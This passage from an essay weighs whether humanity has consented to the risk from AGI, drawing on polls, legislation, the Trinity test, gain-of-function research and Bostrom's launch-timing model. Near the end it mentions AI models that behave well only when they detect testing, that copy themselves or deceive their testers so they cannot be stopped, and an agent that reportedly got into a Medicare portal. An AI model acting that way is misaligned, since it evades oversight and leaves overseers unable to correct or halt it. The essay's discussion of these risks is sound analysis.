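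Other people's use of AI also can't show that non-users consent. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* describes people who spend more time offline and drivers in California who are organising against self-driving cars. Someone can give up every AI product and still face the same risk from AGI as a heavy chatbot user.

### What companies have asked the public

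A company that claims consent should be able to show how it got it, just as a hospital should be able to produce a signed form. In 2016, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, but OpenAI has held no such election. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes him explaining that, if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him.

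Truthdig overstates its case when it says OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked for the public's opinion. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting people about how AI should behave. The same year, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. But neither exercise let people decide whether the companies should build AGI.

### Polls

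If most people had in some sense agreed to AGI, we would expect polls to show support for building it. The available polls mostly show the opposite:

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.
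- YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another campaign group. It found that 60% favoured a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans.
- The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

Random error is a minor problem, since the margin of error on FLI's 64% would be about two percentage points for a simple random sample of 2,000 people. The wording matters more. A question about superhuman AI that is not yet "proven safe" brings the danger to mind, and people might answer differently if it also mentioned cures for diseases or competition with China. FLI and ControlAI both want restrictions, so they had a reason to choose wording that would produce support for them. Pew had no such aim, but its question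 was about AI in daily life, and someone could be worried about deepfakes and still want AGI.

FLI's result also combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop for good. A respondent who says "not until it's safe" might well agree to AGI later.

Polls can't show that people have consented to a project, because approving of it isn't the same as consenting to it. But a poll can show that a claim of widespread agreement is implausible. If 64% of people say that a project should wait, it is hard to argue that most people have accepted it.

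### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. In HitRecord's *Why would you want to build an AI that's smarter than humans?*, one of the first signatories summarised this as waiting until we can prove superintelligence is safe and the public actually wants it.

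Signing a statement is a deliberate act, so it shows more about a person's position than an answer to a pollster does. Each signatory has expressly refused to accept superintelligence under current conditions. In *AI #139*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reported that some people had objected to it.

More than 100,000 people signed the statement, or about one in 80,000 of the world's population. Everyone else's silence doesn't meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent to superintelligence, because most people have probably never heard of the statement and nobody told them that not signing would count as consent. We also can't assume they agree with the signatories, who chose to sign because they already held strong views.

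### Elections and legislation

Politicians have started to campaign on who should control AI. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, asks whether "tech bros" or the American people will be in charge. According to Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), he expects AI to dominate American elections in 2026 and beyond. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wants stricter AI laws, ran for Congress. In the spring, Mowshowitz's *AI #166* described his campaign as a "live underdog" and criticised political spending by a committee it linked to OpenAI.

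Elections give a decision more authority than polls do, but they bundle many issues together. A nurse may vote for a candidate because of his plans for hospitals, even though she hates his position on AI. Her vote doesn't show that she has accepted AGI. A referendum would be much clearer, because voters would answer a single question.

Proposed laws are evidence that some elected representatives object. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres until the United States has strong safeguards, and he warned that superintelligent AI could threaten the human race. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) replied that a moratorium would give rival countries a dangerous advantage, and pointed out that people once feared electricity too.

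A vote against the Sanders bill wouldn't necessarily be a vote for AGI. One senator might oppose it because her state needs the construction jobs, and another because he thinks companies would build the data centres abroad. The bill is also about data centres, many of which have nothing to do with AGI.

A defender of AGI could argue that governments have authorised it by regulating rather than banning it. In September 2025, for example, California passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. If legislators knew about the danger and let the companies continue, perhaps they accepted it on the public's behalf.

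This is a better argument than pointing to the number of ChatGPT users, because a legislature can bind people who disagree. But when a council licenses a fuel depot, it approves a particular site after looking at the risk to the people around it. California's law requires companies to explain how they will manage the risk, but doesn't approve any particular level of it. And a state with about 0.5% of the world's population can't accept a risk on behalf of everyone else.

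The evidence therefore suggests that most people haven't consented to AGI risk. Companies haven't asked them, using a chatbot doesn't count as consent, and no legislature has clearly approved the risk. In the countries where pollsters have asked about superhuman AI, many people say they would refuse it on current terms. If a country held an informed referendum and voted for AGI, its government would have a much stronger claim that citizens had authorised the risk, even though they still couldn't escape it.

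### People without a vote

A national referendum would leave out foreigners. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. Even if every American and every Chinese citizen voted for AGI, more than three-quarters of humanity would have no say, like the Tennessee residents who breathe pollution from turbines in Mississippi.

Other countries might not vote the same way. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. An international body could give every country a voice without necessarily giving every person an equal say. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each have one vote.

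Children don't vote, and about two billion people are under 15. Parents often consent for them, but usually only to what is in the child's interest. A mother can consent to a dangerous heart operation because it is her son's best chance of growing up. It is much less clear that she can consent to risking his life so that other people can have cheaper software. If AGI would probably cure his illness, her consent might be more like consent to the operation.

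Future people can't be asked for their consent. If AGI caused extinction, they would never exist, so nobody in later centuries could complain that they hadn't consented. But if humans permanently lost control, children could be born into that situation for thousands of years, long after the people who made the decision had died. Those children would have neither an exit nor a chance to refuse.

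## Whether a risk that nobody can leave may still be imposed

Most people haven't consented to the risk from AGI, but that alone doesn't make building it wrong. Scientists have run experiments that might have endangered everyone on Earth, and the arguments about those experiments suggest some standards for judging AGI.

### The 1945 Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, the American army exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that such an explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread until it burned the whole atmosphere, which nobody could have escaped by moving away.

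A few physicists and officials on a secret wartime project decided whether to risk igniting the atmosphere with an atomic bomb. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his memoirs that he and Robert Oppenheimer agreed in 1942 never to build the bomb unless calculations firmly ruled this out. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported a looser standard after interviewing Compton: he would have stopped if the chance of ignition were more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did some of the early calculations, later insisted that ignition had been impossible and that no such probability existed.

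Three in a million sounds tiny, but about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

Häggström treats the Trinity nuclear test as a precedent for AI. He quotes a report in which three physicists found it very unlikely that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere but called further work "highly desirable". They wrote that version in 1946, after the test, so nobody in charge could have read it beforehand. He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, and called for more research, but released it anyway.

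Calls for more research are common in scientific papers, so the similar wording isn't strong evidence of recklessness. More importantly, the physicists could use known physics to calculate whether hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI system. By the standard in Compton's memoirs, a company that suspected its system might kill everyone would have to wait until such a calculation was possible.

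The Trinity test didn't ignite the atmosphere, and physicists now know that it couldn't have. But a man who points a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger without checking whether it's loaded is reckless even if it's empty. The Trinity physicists did check, which is a good defence of what they did. That defence is weaker because they and their superiors also decided whether they had checked enough.

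### Experiments that make viruses spread more easily

In 2012, scientists reported that they had created strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that scientists usually do such work to understand how pathogens cause pandemics and to prepare for them. But if a laboratory worker caught one of these strains and took it home, it might cause a pandemic.

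Scientists and their funders decided whether to do the virus experiments. The US government paid for most of the controversial work, and its rules allowed funding if the potential benefits were substantial and the risks manageable, according to Kazinform's *Virus experiments risk unleashing global pandemic, study warns*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, objected that he knew of no proper attempt to weigh the benefits against the risks.

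In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) proposed a stricter standard from the Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. Under this standard, experiments that put lives at risk must offer humanitarian benefits that outweigh the danger and cannot be obtained more safely. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that even a moderately sized research programme would pose a substantial risk to human life.

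Research ethics had mostly concerned people who take part in experiments, while laboratories treated accidental infections as a matter of workplace health. *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson, 2015) argued that the same two tests should apply to research that endangers the public, even if it has no human subjects.

The first principle of the Nuremberg Code requires a subject's voluntary consent. But the two tests that Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson emphasise concern benefit and necessity. An experiment could pass both without anyone asking the public, so the tests are practical for a risk that 8.3 billion people share.

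Much depends on what counts as a safer way to get the benefits. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticised the US health department's principle on safer alternatives for neglecting that different experiments can serve the same values. Suppose one team wants to find out which mutations let bird flu spread between mammals, and another wants to develop a vaccine against every strain. They are asking different questions, but both want to save people from flu, and the second team may not need to create a more dangerous virus. Similarly, someone who wants AGI to cure cancer should explain why a system that only designs drugs wouldn't be enough.

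*Potential risks and benefits of gain-of-function research* (Husbands, Mazza and colleagues, 2015) recounts how accidents at US government laboratories led to a year-long official review beginning in October 2014. The government also stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments and didn't lift that pause until December 2017. A government can therefore halt such research for several years, at least where it funds the work. People in other countries had no vote on when the experiments would resume.

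In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020) thought the pandemic supported some arguments on each side. The pandemic showed how vulnerable societies are to a new pathogen, which is a reason to study such pathogens and also a reason not to create them.

### Small risks that everyone imposes

Ordinary life would be impossible if people needed consent for every risk they imposed. The United States has about 240 million licensed drivers, and drivers there kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year, so an average driver has roughly a 1-in-34,000 chance of killing one each year. Hardly anyone can live out of reach of other people's cars and germs. A risk can therefore be permissible even if people can neither avoid nor refuse it.

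The risk from AGI may be far larger. Häggström points out that even crossing a street could set off a disastrous chain of events, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

He doesn't treat that calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. A stranger could demand someone's wallet by threatening to destroy a trillion worlds, and if the victim thought there was even a tiny chance that the threat was real, he should hand it over according to the calculation. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation when the probability is one in a million, but not when it is the 10% that the median respondent to AI Impacts gave. Most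 people wouldn't need a calculation to refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

### The comparison with industrialisation

Barnett's point that nobody asked society to consent to the industrial revolution can also support the argument that building AGI is permissible. Handloom weavers never agreed to the changes factory owners made to their lives, but their descendants became much richer and healthier. A free society generally lets people build and sell new technology if they obey the law. If governments had treated every factory as an act of aggression against the weavers, they would probably have done more harm than good.

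People could correct many of the harms of industrialisation after they had occurred. Britain restricted child labour in textile mills in 1833, and passed a Clean Air Act four years after the London smog of 1952 killed thousands. Human extinction could not be corrected in this way, because nobody would be left to pass a law.

Even an AGI that did exactly what its owner wanted could take away bargaining power that earlier machines left people with. Mill owners still needed workers, who could strike, and generals need soldiers, who can mutiny. This dependence gave ordinary people some power to demand a share of the benefits. An owner whose AI systems did all the work wouldn't need anyone else's cooperation.

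The comparison with industrialisation is still a reason to be wary of long delays. If a government delayed AGI by six months, even slightly better regulation might make up for what people lost by waiting. People would lose much more from a ten-year delay, and probably only the risk of an irreversible catastrophe could justify it.

### People who would die during a delay

Nobody can move away from ageing either, and about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that AI far more capable than humans might prevent many of these deaths. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about extinction, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

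His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence reversed ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

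$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

Building AGI would raise average life expectancy at any risk of killing everyone below about 97%. At a 97% risk, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, even though everyone would almost certainly die immediately.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The table below shows how it changes if superintelligence adds only 20 years, or if people value each year of life 3% less than the one before. Bostrom uses this 3% discount in some of his other models, and the right-hand column applies it to his simple model.

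| Life expectancy if the launch succeeds | Highest acceptable risk, no discount | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

These figures also assume that the only alternative is never to launch. When Bostrom lets researchers use a delay to make the system safer, the best delay in many of his models is between a few months and several years. He often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to study.

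About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AGI would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would be enough. But if safety research made almost no progress that year, the delay would barely reduce the risk, and people AGI could have saved would have died.

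Bostrom counts only people alive today, not those who might be born later if humanity survives. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer unconvincing because he thinks philosophers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, partly because they care about more than the length and quality of their own lives.

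His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is a gap in the surgery analogy, because a surgeon has to ask a patient who is awake for consent, and somebody could ask humanity too.

The launch date for AGI would be the same for everyone, though a grandmother and her granddaughter may reasonably prefer different dates. Bostrom recognises that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch. But launching early for their benefit would expose young and well-off people to a risk they have good reason to refuse.

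The harm from delaying AGI matters most when a government wants to stop other people from building it. A company that decides not to build AGI fails to rescue people from diseases it didn't cause, but a government that bans AGI blocks a possible rescue and owes an explanation to those who might have lived. A rescuer also owes an explanation to the people he endangers. A lifeguard might be able to reach a drowning man only by driving a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers, but most people would stop him if he had a substantial chance of killing them all.

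### The Faust parameter and accumulated risk

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, so he wouldn't consider a lower total risk from continued AI development a good enough reason to stop. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasoned that AI might protect us from the many other threats to humanity.

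A 2% risk to 8.3 billion people means 166 million expected deaths. That risk is more than 6,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton.

Even if 2% is a reasonable risk for Aaronson to accept, that doesn't mean he may impose it on others. Someone who thinks $1,000 is a fair price for a parachute jump has no right to push another passenger out of the plane. A society would still need a way to combine different people's Faust parameters, and using the average would expose the more cautious half to a risk they reject.

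Häggström declines to state his own figure, but he thinks the current risk is at least 10% and far above it. He also warns against applying the parameter to each new AI model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving $n$ releases would be

$$0.98^n$$

If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases, so extinction would be more likely than not. Five companies that each released two models a year would reach 35 releases in three and a half years. To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

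The total risk depends heavily on the assumption that the releases are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that the method everyone uses to control AI has a fatal flaw, and that the flaw would appear at the first release. Surviving that release would mean the method worked, so the next 34 would add no risk and the total would stay at 2%. The releases probably share some causes of failure, which would reduce the total risk, but later models are more capable, which could increase it.

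The same arithmetic applies to pathogen research. If 42 laboratories each had a 0.3% chance per year of accidentally releasing a dangerous virus, the chance of at least one release in 13 years would be about 81%. Each laboratory could truthfully call its own risk small. A limit on risk therefore has to cover all the laboratories or AI companies together. Otherwise, each one could use up the whole allowance.

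### A share in the benefits, or compensation

Perhaps something else could make it fair to expose people to a risk they can't leave. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can meet this standard, because most people who face danger from cars also travel in them, or at least buy food from shops that lorries supply.

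Imposing the risk of AGI could work to everyone's advantage only if people everywhere shared in the benefits. A cure for ageing would be a large benefit if it reached every village, but nobody has guaranteed a farmer in Malawi that it will reach hers. She also doesn't impose a comparable risk on AI companies, whereas a pedestrian put at risk by drivers may also drive and put them at risk in turn. Even a guaranteed share of the benefits might not work to everyone's advantage, since a healthy 20-year-old has more to lose than an 85-year-old.

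People who are harmed often receive compensation afterwards. The Trinity test scattered radioactive fallout over ranches and villages whose residents the army hadn't warned. In 2025, 80 years later, Congress extended a scheme that pays $100,000 to people with certain cancers to cover New Mexico. Many victims had already died, but their families could claim. If the test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to pay or receive compensation.

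The threat of having to pay damages also encourages companies to take care. It can't discourage them from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. If AI systems permanently took control, there might be survivors but no court that could make anyone pay.

A company could instead pay people in advance. At the $10 million per statistical life used earlier, a 2% chance of death is worth $200,000 to each person. Paying that to 8.3 billion people would cost about $1,660 trillion, more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year. No company could pay even a tenth of that. Payment also doesn't create consent unless people can refuse the money.

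### Authorisation, and overriding a refusal

Häggström asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population", but that may not be enough. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) develops a formal account of how a group's consent could follow from its members' attitudes. The account rules out an option if too few people consent to it, if it disproportionately burdens a minority, or if a clearly better option exists.

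Launching AGI could fail any of these tests. If 60% of voters were over 50 and approved an early launch, the younger 40% could object that they would lose far more years if the launch went wrong. A later and safer launch might also be clearly better for nearly everyone.

What happens without a vote also matters. At present, companies may continue development unless a government stops them. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would reverse this by prohibiting development until it had public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that countries could build up to in stages, and acknowledges that checking compliance might expose sensitive information. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that a prohibition could drive the work underground or abroad, and that lawmakers would struggle to define what it covers.

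Overriding people who refuse a risk may sometimes be permissible. Wong notes that several writers have made consent a requirement for research on geoengineering. Pacaol and Tumulak reply in *Earned Consent* (2026) that this requirement isn't absolute, and that others can override a refusal of solar geoengineering when those refusing are main contributors to the emissions that made it necessary.

This is plausible in simple cases. A man whose bonfire has spread to his neighbour's roof can't refuse to let firefighters cross his lawn. But sulphate particles would affect the whole planet, including Tuvalu, which has produced almost none of the emissions. If Tuvalu and a major polluter both refused the project, the polluter's guilt wouldn't justify overriding Tuvalu's refusal.

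The argument does little to justify imposing AGI on people who object. Bostrom wants superintelligence to rescue people from disease and ageing, which the objectors didn't cause. If the principle applies to AI at all, it might count against the companies building AI. They are creating much of the danger, so their refusal to accept a treaty would count for less than a bystander's.

### A limit on the risk, and the power to stop

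Regulators already limit the risks that industry may impose on people who haven't agreed to them. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive said that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is generally intolerable for a member of the public. It set the limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year.

A 2% risk of extinction spread evenly over 20 years is about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times HSE's limit for a member of the public, and five times the probability it would tolerate for an accident that killed 50. If AGI reduced other dangers by more than it added, each person's total risk could still fall, and this is why Bostrom reaches such a different answer. But HSE doesn't let a chemical company exceed the limit on the grounds that its medicines reduce other risks.

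A limit also requires someone to measure the risk. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small, and that their current safety tests can't do this. Testers can't try every situation a model will face, and a capable model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. The tests can be dangerous too, because a company has to run a model to test it. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal used a model the company had never released.

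The power to stop matters more when nobody can measure the risk well. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. His 16 conditions for such experiments include containing the risks, scaling up gradually and remaining able to stop. He also asks that democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment, and that those affected can influence it and withdraw from it.

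A volunteer who feels ill in a drug trial can exit by withdrawing, and the trial continues with everyone else. Nobody could withdraw from AGI this way, so the closest equivalent would be refusal, the power to end the whole experiment. A person who can't leave therefore has a stronger claim to a say in whether the project stops than a volunteer who can.

Using that power could do harm. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause might backfire:

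- It could come too early, and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.
- An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advanced in a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ended.
- Governments might need oppressive surveillance to enforce it, or might never lift it.

These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but several of them also apply to the pause that Bostrom often recommends, between reaching AGI and deploying it. By then the system would already be capable enough to be dangerous, and its owners would have the most to gain by using it. If it could copy itself to other computers or deceive the people testing it, it might no longer be possible to stop. Someone other than the company would need to be able to stop it before it reached that point.
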